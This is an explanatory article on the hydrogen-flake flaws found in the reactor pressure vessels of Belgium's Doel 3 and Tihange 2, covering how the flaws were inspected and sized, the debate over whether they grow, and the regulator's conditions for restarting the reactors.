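# The restarts of Belgium's Doel 3 and Tihange 2 reactors over the objections of neighbouring states

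## The two reactors, the flaws in their vessels and who could order a stop

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 were two of Belgium's seven nuclear reactors. Doel lies on the Scheldt, close to the Dutch border, and Tihange on the Meuse near Huy. Electrabel, the Belgian arm of the French energy group Engie (then called GDF Suez), ran both. In the summer of 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws inside the steel vessel that holds Doel 3's core, and in September they found similar ones at Tihange 2. Both reactors stayed shut until the Belgian nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), let them restart in 2013. They were shut down again in 2014 after unexpected test results, and FANC approved a second restart in November 2015. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg contested that approval through expert review, diplomacy and the courts. Doel 3 closed permanently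 in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023.

### The pressure vessel

Both units were pressurised water reactors. Water flows through the core, picks up heat, and passes it on in the steam generators to a separate circuit that drives the turbine. The water in the first circuit has to stay liquid at about 300°C. In a provisional report that January, FANC (2013) put the pressure needed for this at roughly 155 bar. A kitchen pressure cooker, which also keeps water liquid above its normal boiling point, reaches about two bar.

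The reactor pressure vessel holds the core and this water. At Doel 3 and Tihange 2 it was 4.4 metres across and about 13 metres high, weighed 330 tonnes and had a wall up to 20 centimetres thick. The makers welded it together from forged steel rings and lined the inside with a few millimetres of stainless steel against corrosion. Nearly all the flaws were in the two rings that surround the core, called the upper and lower core shells.

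Designers of nuclear plants usually assume that parts will break, and they add systems to cope. If a pipe bursts, for example, pumps inject emergency water. The reactor vessel is an exception. If its wall splits, water runs out of the container that the pumps are meant to fill, and the core may melt. FANC stated that the plants' safety studies did not cover a failure of the vessel and that the existing safety systems could not handle one. Designers rely instead on wide margins in the steel and the construction, which are meant to make failure "virtually impossible".

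Electrabel therefore had to meet an unusually strict standard. It had to demonstrate "with certainty", in FANC's words, that the vessel would hold in every circumstance despite its flaws, and could not argue instead that the plant could survive a cracked vessel. The design makes no provision for replacing a vessel, so if the demonstration failed, the reactor would have to close permanently.

### How the flakes formed

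Inspectors work with echoes, and they record a signal that suggests a flaw as an *indication*. The indications in these vessels pointed to hydrogen flakes, small flat cracks that steelmakers have long known about. FANC called hydrogen flaking the most likely origin and found no other plausible one, but added that only cutting up the vessels could have established the origin with certainty.

Molten steel absorbs hydrogen from moisture in the air, and it can hold less of the gas as it cools. A thin plate loses the surplus through its surface, but in a very thick forging much of it cannot escape in time. The trapped hydrogen gathers in tiny cavities, often around specks of manganese sulphide, and the pressure there rises as the temperature drops, until the steel cracks.

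The flakes form in thin streaks called ghost lines. When a large ingot solidifies, some zones end up richer in carbon and impurities than the rest, and forging draws these zones out into streaks. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* (2015) reports that metallurgists cut open a similar French forging and found flakes only in such streaks. The flakes lie almost parallel to the inner surface of the wall, with an average tilt of about 4 degrees and a maximum of 15.

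Electrabel's *Hydrogen inclusions*, a page on the company's website, gives the public a simpler explanation. It describes bubbles that the forge "rolled flat", on average 12 to 16 millimetres long and about as thin as cigarette paper. Electrabel complains on the same page that the media wrongly called them cracks. FANC, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, also described bubbles rolled flat, but called the result "tiny hairline cracks". AIB-Vinçotte, the inspection body that reviewed the findings, thought it likely that the flakes appeared after forging, while the steel cooled, which would mean they were not rolled flat. On either account, they formed in the 1970s, before the reactors began operating.

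Krupp poured the steel ingots for the vessels in Bochum, Germany, aiming for a hydrogen content of at most 1.5 parts per million, below the permitted 1.7. The Dutch company Rotterdamsche Droogdok Maatschappij (RDM) did the main forging. Cockerill in Belgium and Framatome in France added the lining and assembled the parts. Germany and the Netherlands, which supplied the forged steel, later objected to the restarts.

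That division of labour may have contributed to the flaws. A company that both pours and forges normally moves the ingot to the forge while it is still hot. With one exception, the pieces for Doel 3 and Tihange 2 cooled to room temperature before the journey to Rotterdam. Experts from foreign regulators listed this cooling and inadequate heat treatment as possible factors, but the surviving files contain too little detail about the heat treatment to settle the question. Some rings forged in a similar way had no flakes at all. In its final report that May, FANC (2013) accepted Electrabel's further information on why the rings differed, which included the size of the ingots and their combined sulphur and hydrogen content among the contributing factors.

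Nobody has explained why the flakes passed inspection. RDM knew about the problem, having rejected a ring intended for Tihange 2 because of hydrogen flakes and made a new one. Yet the manufacturing files for the affected rings mention no flakes, and foreign experts who studied RDM's procedures concluded that its inspectors could have detected them and should have reported them. One optional, intermediate inspection report describes a large area of indications in Doel 3's upper core shell, but it may be misfiled and may concern the lower shell, where most of the flaws turned up in 2012. FANC considered human error as an explanation but could not prove it, and set no further requirement because there were no more documents to examine.

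### Embrittlement and RTNDT

The core shells are also the part of the vessel that ages fastest. Neutrons from the core strike the steel and knock atoms out of place. Over the years this reduces the steel's toughness, its ability to deform slightly and stop a crack from spreading. Engineers call this loss embrittlement.

Exposure is measured by fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. In its original safety case for Doel 3, Electrabel (2013) put the fluence after 40 years of operation at 6.2 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre for Doel 3 and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for Tihange 2.

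The measure of the damage is a temperature. Steel of this type is tough when warm and brittle when cold, like toffee, which bends in a warm pocket and shatters straight from the fridge. RTNDT, the reference temperature for nil-ductility transition, marks where one behaviour gives way to the other. A higher RTNDT means a more brittle steel, because the metal then has to be warmer before it behaves well. In its simplest form the sum is:

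RTNDT after irradiation = RTNDT of the new steel + the shift caused by neutrons

The shift in RTNDT grows with fluence and depends on the steel's copper, nickel and phosphorus content. The starting value matters too. The ring first made to carry Doel 3's nozzles, where the pipes join the vessel, had too high an RTNDT when new, so the builders rejected it. They gave Doel 3 the ring made for Tihange 2 and had another forged for Tihange 2.

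In normal running, at around 300°C, the steel is well above the temperature at which it turns brittle. The danger is an accident in which cold emergency water pours into a hot vessel that is still under pressure. The inner face of the wall cools, but the hot steel behind it keeps it from shrinking freely. This puts the inner face under tension just as the cold makes it less tough, and a crack that had been harmless for decades could start to spread.

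Operators track this ageing with capsules of sample steel hung inside the vessel. The capsules sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does and receive neutrons faster, so each one shows roughly what the wall will be like some years later. By 2012 Electrabel had withdrawn all four original capsules from each reactor, and their total neutron exposure corresponded to at least 60 years of operation. But the capsules held ordinary vessel steel. No flaked sample from either vessel existed, so any estimate of how flaked steel ages had to be based on another forging.

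### Who proposes, who reviews and who decides

As the licence holder, Electrabel had to make the argument for running the reactors. It submitted a *safety case* for each reactor, a documented argument with supporting evidence. Laborelec and Tractebel Engineering, two companies in the same group, helped to write the safety cases, as did outside laboratories. Belgian rules also required Electrabel's own nuclear safety department to carry out a separate review before the regulator decided.

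The documents then went to two reviewers. Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, examined the operator's analysis. AIB-Vinçotte, the authorised inspection body, checked the ultrasonic inspections and compliance with the American engineering code under which the vessels were built. FANC weighed both reviews and made its own judgement on whether to accept the case, reject it or attach conditions. It chose to attach conditions in January 2013.

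FANC falls under Belgium's interior ministry, and its chart of the 2013 procedure ended with a proposal to the "political authorities". But FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) described the final decision as the agency's own. Germany's federal environment ministry took the same view, telling the German parliament that FANC was responsible for assessing the two plants and deciding whether they kept running (BMUB, 2016).

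Accounts differ on who stopped the reactors in 2012. Electrabel's website presents the stop as the company's own choice, while Nuclear Engineering International reported that FANC ordered it. FANC's provisional report partly supports both accounts, since its summary says the operator kept the units shut and a later page says the operator and the safety authority extended Doel 3's outage together. Doel 3 was already offline for planned maintenance when the flaws were found, so FANC's power to refuse a restart mattered more than who ordered the stop. In March 2014, Electrabel itself took both reactors offline early, as a precaution, when test results undercut its safety case. It then needed FANC's approval again to restart them.

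Neighbouring states could give their views in this procedure but had no vote, because licensing a reactor is a national power. FANC involved them early. It emailed the other European regulators on 25 July 2012, held an information meeting in Brussels on 16 August, and set up three working groups on inspection methods, metallurgy and fracture, with experts proposed by foreign authorities. Experts from Germany, the Netherlands and nine other countries attended the first session in October. Luxembourg does not appear on FANC's list. The experts gave individual opinions. FANC did not ask them to reach a consensus, and nobody wrote a formal assessment at the end.

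A separate international review board produced a report with a recommendation on whether the reactors could operate. FANC had chosen the board's members, including a specialist from GRS, the German organisation for reactor safety research. FANC wrote more than once that the final evaluation remained Belgian, whatever the outside experts advised. It also held that its conclusions covered only Doel 3 and Tihange 2, and that similar vessels abroad were a matter for the authorities there.

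### Distances and dates

News reports put Tihange 60 to 70 kilometres from Germany, and BMUB puts it at about 60. The other distances below are approximate, measured in a straight line on a map from each plant to the nearest point of the border.

| Plant | Netherlands | Germany | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel | 3 km | 115 km | 180 km |
| Tihange | 40 km | 60 km | 65 km |

The Netherlands thus had both plants close by, while for Germany and Luxembourg the nearer concern was Tihange.

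The main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 and 1983 | Doel 3, then Tihange 2, first supplies the Belgian grid. |
| June 2012 | Inspectors find flaw indications in Doel 3's vessel during a planned outage. The reactor stays shut. |
| September 2012 | Inspectors find similar indications at Tihange 2, which also stays shut. |
| 5 December 2012 | Electrabel submits its first safety cases. |
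| January 2013 | FANC sets conditions, some to meet before a restart and some after it. |
| 17 May 2013 | FANC authorises the first restart. |
| June 2013 | Both reactors resume operation. |
| March 2014 | Electrabel stops both reactors after unexpected test results. |
| 17 November 2015 | FANC announces its approval of a second restart, for operation up to the age of 40 years. |
| December 2015 | Tihange 2 restarts. BMUB dates Doel 3's return to service to January 2016. |
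| 2022 | Doel 3 closes for good. |
| 2023 | Tihange 2 closes for good. |

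## Measuring the flaws and checking whether they grow

Electrabel was looking for a different defect when it found the flakes. Welding the stainless steel lining onto a reactor vessel can leave small cracks in the steel directly underneath, as operators knew from the French plant at Tricastin. These underclad cracks run at right angles to the wall's surface, so the pressure in the vessel pulls them open. In June 2012 Electrabel checked Doel 3 for them with the MIS-B, a machine that had inspected the welds of Belgium's reactor vessels for more than thirty years. The machine found no underclad cracks, but it recorded many echoes from flaws lying almost parallel to the wall. In July Electrabel inspected the full thickness of the steel and found more of these flaws deeper in. Tihange 2 turned out to have fewer flaws than Doel 3.

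FANC needed to know how many flaws there were, how large they were and whether they were growing. If the flaws had not changed since the 1970s, the reactor vessels had already operated with them for thirty years. That record would be much weaker evidence of safety if the flaws were growing.

### How ultrasonic inspection finds and sizes a flake

A probe sends a pulse of high-frequency sound into the steel, and a flaw reflects part of it. The delay of the echo gives the flaw's depth. Inspectors compare the strength of the echo with that from a reference hole, drilled 2 millimetres across, and express the difference in decibels. Each drop of 6 decibels halves the strength, so an echo at −24 decibels is a sixteenth as strong as the one from the reference hole.

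Flakes lie in the wall nearly parallel to its surface, so a beam aimed straight through the wall hits them face on and returns a good echo. Inspectors still have to choose a reporting threshold, below which they treat an echo as noise. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false flaws recorded but causes inspectors to miss more of the faint ones.

To size a flaw, the machine then moves the probe across it, and the software marks the edges where the echo has dropped 6 decibels, to half its peak. This works for a smooth, flat reflector, but a hydrogen flake has many small facets, some of which tilt away from the probe and send back little sound. Its echo can have several peaks, one much higher than the others. The software discarded the weaker parts of the same flake as noise because their echoes were less than half the highest peak.

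### The discovery of February 2014

FANC had warned in its provisional report of January 2013 that the count might be too low, because the inspections could have missed flaws that were tilted, hidden, small or close to the lining. It therefore required Electrabel to qualify the inspection method fully by the next planned refuelling outage, which meant proving on real flakes that the method finds and measures them correctly. Both reactors restarted before that work was complete.

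For the proof, the inspectors needed flakes they could cut open. Electrabel had access to VB395, a ring forged for a French steam generator and rejected because of hydrogen flakes. The inspectors took a block of it, heat-treated it and lined it with stainless steel so that sound would travel through it as through the reactor wall, and cut it into three. They left the first piece as it was, machined the surface of the second at an angle of 15 degrees to imitate steeply tilted flakes, and planed down the third to bring the flakes closer to the probe.

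They then chose about 100 indications from the ultrasonic data, cut out the corresponding flakes and sliced each one at one-millimetre intervals. They used the slices to reconstruct each flake's true shape, position and tilt. Specialists from Areva's inspection company Intercontrôle carried out the qualification, and AIB-Vinçotte supervised it.

In February 2014 Electrabel told the Belgian authorities that the measurement method used in 2012 had underestimated the size of flakes in the test block. Electrabel's safety case refers to "some flaws", but FANC's *Final Evaluation Report 2015* (2015) refers to "a significant number". It adds that the 2012 measurements of flaws in the two reactors, which were used in the strength calculations for the first restart, may also have been too low.

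Electrabel's own nuclear safety department, the Service de Contrôle Physique (SCP), reported the size of the error in its *Report on Independent Analysis and Advice Regarding the Safety Case 2015* (2015). The average indication in the test block measured 15.3 by 11.6 millimetres under the 2012 procedure and 32.8 by 25.1 millimetres under the corrected one. Some of that increase comes from the correction, which tends to merge neighbouring flakes into one large indication, but the 2012 procedure had still underestimated the size of the flaws.

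### Three corrections

Electrabel first changed the sizing rule. The software now looks for secondary peaks near the highest one and measures the drop from the outermost of them. With this rule, the great majority of indications on the test block measured larger than the real flakes.

The second change lowered the reporting thresholds, from −18 to −24 decibels in the layer nearest the lining and from −12 to −24 for one deeper probe. Electrabel chose the new levels using computer simulations, which let it vary the tilt, depth and size of a flaw far more widely than test blocks allow. The software could only model perfectly smooth flaws, so the specialists entered the true dimensions of the flakes they had cut up, compared the calculated echoes with the measured ones, and lowered the thresholds to make up for the difference. They aimed to detect flakes of 6 millimetres or more with a tilt of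 up to 16 degrees, one degree more than the steepest flake found in the French steel.

Electrabel also replaced the probe for the first few centimetres of steel with a more sensitive one.

Electrabel kept its 2012 rule for measuring one dimension, how far a flaw extends through the thickness of the wall. Its safety case states that the cut flakes confirmed this rule as conservative. According to SCP, however, it appeared during the qualification that the rule could also undersize flaws in this direction, and Electrabel developed an alternative. At the inspection body's request, Electrabel compared the two on about 1,500 indications in Doel 3's lower core shell. They agreed for indications up to 20 millimetres across, but the alternative gave greater heights for the largest ones. SCP accepted the old rule after Electrabel repeated its strength calculation with the greater heights and found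 that the outcome held.

### The new count

Electrabel inspected both vessels again in 2014 with the corrected procedure. It reported about 60% more indications than in 2012.

| Part inspected | 2012 | 2014 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 3, upper core shell | 857 | 1,440 | 68% |
| Doel 3, lower core shell | 7,205 | 11,607 | 61% |
| Doel 3, both core shells | 8,062 | 13,047 | 62% |
| Tihange 2, both core shells | 2,011 | 3,149 | 57% |
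| Both reactors | 10,073 | 16,196 | 61% |

In Tihange 2, 1,931 of the 2,011 indications found in 2012 were in the upper core shell. The table leaves out 301 indications that lay exactly where Doel 3's lining meets the steel. Electrabel took these for harmless welding imperfections, but could not be certain that none of them were flakes. It counted them as flakes in its strength calculations.

FANC published the new totals in February 2015, a year after the discovery of the sizing error. World Nuclear News, in *Further flaws found in Belgian reactor vessels*, quoted FANC's explanation that the thresholds "had to be lowered to ensure the proper detection of all flaw indications". NucNet's *More Flaws Discovered On Belgium's Doel-3 And Tihange-2 RPVs* (Mitev, 2015) counted the indications as flaws and reported that Doel 3 had 13,047 instead of the 8,000 identified before, so a reader could easily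 have concluded that 5,000 cracks had formed in two years.

At SCP's request, Electrabel applied only the new sizing rule to the raw data from 2012. Doel 3's total fell from 8,062 to 7,765 because some neighbouring indications merged. The new sizing rule therefore cannot explain the higher count, which leaves the lower thresholds, the new probe or real change in the steel as possible causes.

Bel V's *Safety Evaluation Report* (2015) shows that the reviewers did not assume the harmless explanation was correct. The increase was much larger than Bel V had expected. Bel V was most concerned about the first 10 millimetres of steel beneath the lining of Doel 3's lower core shell, the part that an injection of cold water would stress most. The number of indications there had doubled, whereas lowering the old probe's threshold by the same 6 decibels on the test block had raised the count only from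 nine to ten.

Bel V asked Electrabel to examine these shallow indications separately. The new ones were scattered over the shell and formed no clusters. On average they were about half as long and wide as those reported in 2012, and none exceeded 24 millimetres. In two sample sectors, Electrabel found 104 new indications whose echoes were strong enough to pass the old threshold, so the lower threshold could not account for them. Electrabel attributed them to the new probe, which responds much better to very small flakes. Bel V agreed that the probe explained a significant part of the increase.

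The largest indications also raised the suspicion that the flakes had grown. The longest in Doel 3's lower core shell measured 68 millimetres in 2012 and 179 in 2014. Metallurgists consider a single flake of more than about 25 to 30 millimetres practically impossible, so either the inspectors were reading groups of flakes as one or small flakes had grown together. Electrabel showed that the largest indications covered places where the 2012 inspection had reported several separate ones. The 2014 inspection used a threshold of a sixteenth of the reference instead of a quarter, so the gaps between them could no longer be distinguished.

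Bel V then asked about large indications that had no counterpart in 2012. The longest measured 55 millimetres, and the largest again had several peaks, as a cluster would. A flake's facets date from its formation, so growth in service should add a smooth rim, which would return a strong, even echo. Electrabel saw no such rims in either vessel, which was a further argument against growth. Bel V accepted this argument on the assumption that flakes grow by fatigue like any other crack.

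If most of the new indications came from better equipment, they were already there in 2012 and the vessels were in a worse state than the first restart decision assumed. Bel V wrote that the flaking damage was more severe than estimated and had "substantially increased structural significance". The average density in the affected zones of Doel 3's lower core shell rose from 5.0 to 6.4 indications per litre of steel. The most common distance between neighbouring indications in the layer just under the lining fell from 10–15 millimetres to 5–10. The average size of an indication in the lower core shell rose from 10.1 to 17.0 millimetres. That increase is hard to reconcile with Electrabel's statement that the size distribution remained practically unchanged.

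The inspectors also looked for flaws that the straight beam might have missed. They found no steeply tilted flakes with an extra 15-degree probe, and no cracks linking flakes at different depths with eight 45-degree probes. Bel V asked what would happen at a threshold of −30 decibels in the layer just under the lining. Electrabel answered that there would be a small percentage more indications, some of them probably false, and Bel V was satisfied. The new indications lay in the same parts of the steel as the old ones, and the rest of the shells remained clear.

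### Comparing 2012 with 2014

To find out whether the flakes had grown, Electrabel had to remove the effect of its own improvements to the inspection method. It reanalysed the raw data from both inspections using the 2012 thresholds and the new sizing rule. The inspectors then matched each 2014 indication with its 2012 counterpart. Where they found none, they searched the 2012 data for an echo in the same place that had been just too weak to report. They compared the strength and dimensions of each pair, allowing for the tolerances of the French inspection code RSE-M.

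No indication had changed beyond those tolerances, and none was new. AIB-Vinçotte agreed with this reading of the data.

Electrabel concluded that the re-inspection "confirms that the flakes are stable". Bel V called the result positive but pointed out that the reactors had run for less than a year between the two inspections, which it considered too short to provide experimental evidence that the flakes did not grow. FANC repeated this reservation almost word for word. It judged significant growth unlikely, partly because the flaws still looked like typical hydrogen flakes after thirty years of operation.

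Electrabel left this reservation out of some of what it published. The company argued against growth caused by hydrogen by citing the absence of change after "one complete cycle", although Bel V put the running time at less than one operating cycle. Electrabel also states on its website that FANC concluded the inclusions "are not evolving over time".

### The hypothesis of Bogaerts and Macdonald

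In February 2015, within days of the announcement of the new counts, the materials scientists Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, publicly suggested a reason why the flakes might be growing. FANC's *Doel 3 & Tihange 2 RPV issue* (2015) describes their hypothesis and the inquiry that followed.

Reactor water contains hydrogen, and corrosion and radiation produce more. Single hydrogen atoms are small enough to migrate through steel. Bogaerts and Macdonald proposed that some of them reach the flakes, where they combine into hydrogen gas. If the gas cannot escape, its pressure builds over the years and may force the flake open. This kind of damage is well known in the petrochemical industry as hydrogen blistering and hydrogen-induced cracking. The extra hydrogen might also make the surrounding steel more brittle.

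In an August 2015 paper with two co-authors, they wrote that it was still unclear whether the cracks were only a manufacturing fault or also had an "operational component". They did not claim to have shown that the flakes were growing. They left open whether the reactors would have to close, but insisted on frequent inspections after any restart.

Electrabel had considered and dismissed this mechanism in 2012. It estimated that the steel took up well below 0.1 parts per million of hydrogen in operation, while Bel V put the level at which flakes form in heavy forgings at about 0.8. Early Soviet-designed reactors have no stainless steel lining, so more hydrogen can enter their vessels, but Electrabel knew of no such cracking in them. It also argued that if hydrogen from the water made the flakes grow, the largest would be closest to the water, but the largest lay 40 to 60 millimetres deep.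 The two professors considered this treatment inadequate.

FANC's scientific council recommended an inquiry on 27 February. In March the agency reconvened its national expert group, four Belgian professors of engineering from Ghent, Liège, Louvain-la-Neuve and Leuven. FANC described all four as independent of Electrabel and the two critics, though one taught at Bogaerts's university. The group held hearings on 14 April and 29 May 2015. Bogaerts attended both and Macdonald the first. Three outside specialists wrote reports: Peter Scott, formerly of Framatome and Areva; Liane Smith of the consultancy WG Intetech; and Joris Proost of the university in Louvain-la-Neuve. Bogaerts had recommended Scott and Smith.

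The dispute was over whether hydrogen gas can get trapped in a flake. Scott found that Electrabel had wrongly treated the sources of hydrogen separately, when they act together on one surface, but he reached the same conclusion as Electrabel. He argued that the hydrogen dissolved in the reactor water limits the pressure that can develop in the steel to about 0.35 atmospheres at 300°C and 2 atmospheres at room temperature, and that corrosion and radiation could not raise it much further.

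FANC found further support in a conference talk by Peter Andresen of General Electric's research centre. Andresen thought the flaking raised concerns that needed serious investigation, but he explained that hydrogen gas in a flake can split back into atoms at the steel surface, migrate through the steel and eventually leave through the outside of the vessel. The pressure in the flake therefore cannot keep rising. The lining also slows the supply of hydrogen, because stainless steel is about 200 times less permeable to hydrogen than the steel behind it.

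In September 2015 the expert group reported that hydrogen could not make the flakes grow at the operating temperature of 300°C, because the pressure was too low and the steel too tough. It was less satisfied about cooldowns, when the pressure in a flake may rise just as the steel loses toughness. The group judged a conclusive experiment technically unfeasible, so it had to rely on a numerical model from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN. It thought the method was sound, but the explanations lacked the detail it needed to judge how cautious the assumptions were.

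The group recommended that Electrabel show that its predicted pressures during cooling were on the high side. It also recommended that Electrabel calculate the load on the worst flakes in an unplanned emergency cooldown, with the hydrogen pressure added to the stresses from heat and water pressure. FANC's main report lists the group's recommendations but omits one for regular ultrasonic testing.

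Electrabel answered in October. For a normal cooldown, from 300°C to 25°C in 24 hours, it assumed a hydrogen pressure of 100 bar inside the most critical flakes, although it expected the true figure to be around 1 bar or less. Even at that pressure, the effect on those flakes was small and did not change its conclusions. It also modelled an emergency in which a small pipe breaks and cold water enters the vessel. The stress on the flakes peaks about 1,000 seconds after the break, but the hydrogen pressure peaks several days later because hydrogen migrates slowly, so the two loads do not peak together.

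FANC and Bel V judged these answers adequate, and on 6 November FANC ruled out hydrogen-induced cracking as a way for the flakes to grow. The case against the hypothesis was strong because it rested on a physical limit as well as a model, and one of the specialists Bogaerts had proposed made the argument. But it relied on theory, calculation and experience elsewhere, since nobody could reproduce the conditions in the vessel wall. FANC noted that its order for repeated inspections was in line with what Bogaerts had asked for.

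### Growth by fatigue

The remaining way the flaws could grow was fatigue. Each time a reactor heats up and cools down, the stress in the vessel wall rises and falls, and a crack may lengthen slightly. Electrabel added up these small increases over the vessel's whole service life, using the growth rates in the American engineering code. It assumed that even the smallest stress cycle makes a crack grow, and it replaced each nearly flat flake with its projection onto an upright plane, where the pressure pulls on it directly.

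The largest growth found for any flaw in Doel 3 was 3.19% of the flaw's size. That would lengthen a 17-millimetre flaw, the average in the reactor's lower core shell, by about half a millimetre. Bel V gives 1.2% for Tihange 2.

Bel V called these values "low but still significant", and held that a vessel whose failure nobody plans for should have no growing cracks at all. It was reassured that the largest growth fell from 3.2% to 0.2% when Electrabel used the flake's real tilt instead of the upright projection. It was also reassured that the highest values belonged to the biggest indications, which were clusters of small flakes with sound steel in between. Bel V concluded that fatigue growth over forty years was not significant.

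An inspection could hardly check such a prediction, because the narrowest beam of the MIS-B is 3 millimetres wide, several times the growth Electrabel expected of an average flaw over forty years. Repeated inspections could, however, reveal much faster growth, which would mean the fatigue calculation was wrong or some other mechanism was at work.

### Inspections after the second restart

Electrabel had offered to inspect each vessel once more, at the end of the next fuel cycle. When FANC approved the second restart, it made this inspection compulsory and required further ones at least every three years, using the qualified procedure on the full thickness of both core shells.

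WISE Nederland (2020), a Dutch anti-nuclear group, analysed the report on Doel 3's 2019 inspection and drew attention to 178 new indications, equal to 1.4% of the total found in 2014. The group regarded these as a change in themselves, and objected that comparing old and new measurements provides no information about an indication that has no old measurement.

The objection is fair, but a new indication is not necessarily a new crack. Thousands of faint echoes lie close to the threshold, and a slight difference in the position of the probe can lift some of them above it. A count alone therefore cannot distinguish old flaws from new ones, but inspectors can do so by searching the earlier data for a weak echo in the same place, as they did in 2014.

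WISE Nederland also accused Electrabel of exceeding the three-year limit between inspections, at an age when the reactors needed more frequent checks. It said people outside the company could follow the flaws only through these inspection reports.

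## The 2013 approval: restarting while tests were still under way

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 first restarted in June 2013, before Electrabel had qualified its inspection method or tested how flaked steel ages under radiation. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange* (2015) describes how both reactors had to stay shut until Electrabel demonstrated that the flaws did not affect their safety. Too much doubt about Electrabel's argument was enough to keep them shut, without FANC having to prove that the vessels were dangerous.

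### The safety cases of December 2012

Electrabel submitted its two safety cases on 5 December 2012 and concluded that both reactors could restart at once, without restrictions. That month it announced plans to restart them in January, according to *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* (2013), a critical study commissioned by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament.

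Electrabel argued that the flakes dated from manufacture and were not growing, and that its inspection tended to overstate their size. It then calculated the largest acceptable size for each flaw under the worst conditions, and every flaw was below its limit. The narrowest margin was 10% at Doel 3, for a group of flaws in the lower core shell, and 64% at Tihange 2.

The weakest part of the argument concerned the steel itself. Laboratories had tested more than 400 samples, but FANC's provisional report shows that Electrabel still had no mechanical test results from the flaked zones of VB395, the rejected French forging. To cover this gap, Electrabel added 50°C to the RTNDT predicted for ordinary vessel steel, so its calculations treated the flaked steel as more brittle than the formula suggested. It estimated that only 17°C of this was needed to account for the streaks that contain the flakes,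 which have more impurities and are therefore more sensitive to neutrons. The other 33°C was a reserve for whatever it had not measured.

As precautions, Electrabel also offered to heat and cool both reactors more slowly, retrain the operators on a simulator, and keep Doel 3's emergency water at 30°C to reduce the thermal shock if it were injected. It estimated that the warmer water would increase the acceptable size of flaws near the inner surface by 20%.

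### The advice of the expert groups

FANC's International Expert Review Board, made up of a Belgian chairman and six specialists from Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, reported on 15 January 2013. In *Doel 3* (2013), the board judged the safety case "sound and consistent with current technological understanding", subject to conditions. It had questioned Electrabel's experts at length but took the company's data and computer results as correct.

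They were confident largely because most of the flaws carry little load. A crack starts to spread when the load at its tip, expressed as a stress intensity, exceeds the toughness of the steel. Vessel steel keeps a toughness of at least 20 MPa√m (the unit of stress intensity) however brittle it becomes. Electrabel calculated that only two single flaws and two groups of flaws, all in Doel 3, exceeded that value. The size of the allowance, whether 50°C or much more, therefore made no difference for the thousands of other flaws.

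The International Expert Review Board had doubts about the allowance for those few flaws. The ghost lines, where the flakes lie, might contain 35% more phosphorus than the surrounding steel, so the true effect of radiation might be "substantially greater" than Electrabel's figure of 17°C. Electrabel had also estimated the effects of impurities, crack direction and radiation separately and added them up, but no test had combined them.

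The only thing the board asked Electrabel to do before a restart was repeat its calculation with an allowance of up to 100°C. If the vessels still passed, the reactors could run safely while the laboratories examined the ghost lines. The other conditions, such as checking the lining near the worst flaws and accounting for the slow ageing of hot steel, could be met shortly after the restart.

FANC called this precondition "no longer relevant", saying that its own requirements for tests before the restart already covered it. That reasoning is weak, because those tests used flaked steel that had never been exposed to neutrons, and FANC left the study of both the ghost lines' chemistry and irradiated steel until after the restart. The 100°C calculation was meant to cover the period before those studies were done. In May FANC listed several extra calculations that Electrabel had made for the worst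 flaw in Doel 3, such as moving the flaw right up to the lining or tilting it a further 5 degrees, but the list did not include a 100°C allowance.

The four Belgian professors who would later examine the hydrogen hypothesis had similar doubts. In *Report of the National Scientific Expert Group on the RPVD3T2*, Denys, Noels and colleagues (2013) considered Electrabel's toughness values cautious overall, but wrote that the phosphorus in the ghost lines meant a shift above 50°C "could be needed". The only study they knew of on this effect had found a shift of about 80°C at low exposure and about 40°C at high exposure. They also held that great caution in one step of the analysis cannot make up for too little in another when a component must never fail.

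They were more worried about the inspection. They thought a restart was justified only if an expert confirmed that the real flaws were "no worse" than the reported ones. FANC replied that the appropriate independent expert was AIB-Vinçotte, which was already supervising the inspections. In a follow-up report that April, the professors' group, formally the National Scientific Expert Group (2013), wrote that Electrabel's additional tests and analyses confirmed its general conclusions.

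### Sixteen requirements, five of them for later

FANC published its provisional report at the end of January 2013. The agency saw no reason to close the reactors permanently, but it found that the open questions weakened confidence in the safety case, and it made a restart conditional on further work. FANC later numbered its requirements from 1 to 16. Electrabel had to meet eleven of them before the restart and the other five, the mid-term requirements, by the end of the next refuelling outage.

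| Subject | Before the restart | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Six checks on the 2012 method and results, for example whether it had missed steeply tilted flaws or flaws in places the probe could not reach | Full qualification of the method |
| Growth of the flaws | – | A repeat inspection of both vessels |
| Properties of the steel | Strength and toughness tests on flaked steel; measurements of leftover hydrogen | Tests on irradiated flaked steel; the chemistry and toughness of the ghost lines; ageing by heat |
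| Strength of the vessel | A calculation that includes tilted flaws the inspection may have missed; tests on larger samples | – |
| The vessel as a whole | A load test | – |

Electrabel had wanted about a year for tests on larger samples, but FANC insisted on them before the restart. Electrabel's plan did not include tests on irradiated flaked steel. AIB-Vinçotte asked for them because it knew of no data on how radiation affects steel with flakes, but it too classed them as mid-term.

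Electrabel submitted a plan for meeting the requirements on 4 February, and FANC approved it three days later. According to Greens/EFA, the deadline for the results was the end of March. Electrabel delivered them on 15 April for Tihange 2 and 26 April for Doel 3.

### The load test

In the load test, Electrabel put the actual vessels under higher pressure than in normal service and checked whether any crack responded. All the other requirements concerned samples, inspection data or calculations.

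AIB-Vinçotte and Bel V had both asked for this test. The foreign regulators' experts disagreed about its usefulness. Some countries carry out such a test every ten years, but it exposes staff to radiation, and the sounds it records can be misread. FANC ordered it only to show that the vessels contained nothing unexpected, and said expressly that it could not validate Electrabel's calculations. A vessel would pass only if the instruments recorded no crack starting or spreading.

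The pressure reached 177.4 bar at Doel 3 and 178.3 bar at Tihange 2, more than 110% of the highest pressure in the preceding operating cycles. Sensors on the vessels picked up acoustic emission, the faint sound that steel gives off when a crack moves. They could locate a sound only to within a sixth of the vessel's circumference. Electrabel then repeated the ultrasonic inspection of both core shells at Doel 3 and the upper one at Tihange 2, and found the same indications with the same dimensions as in 2012.

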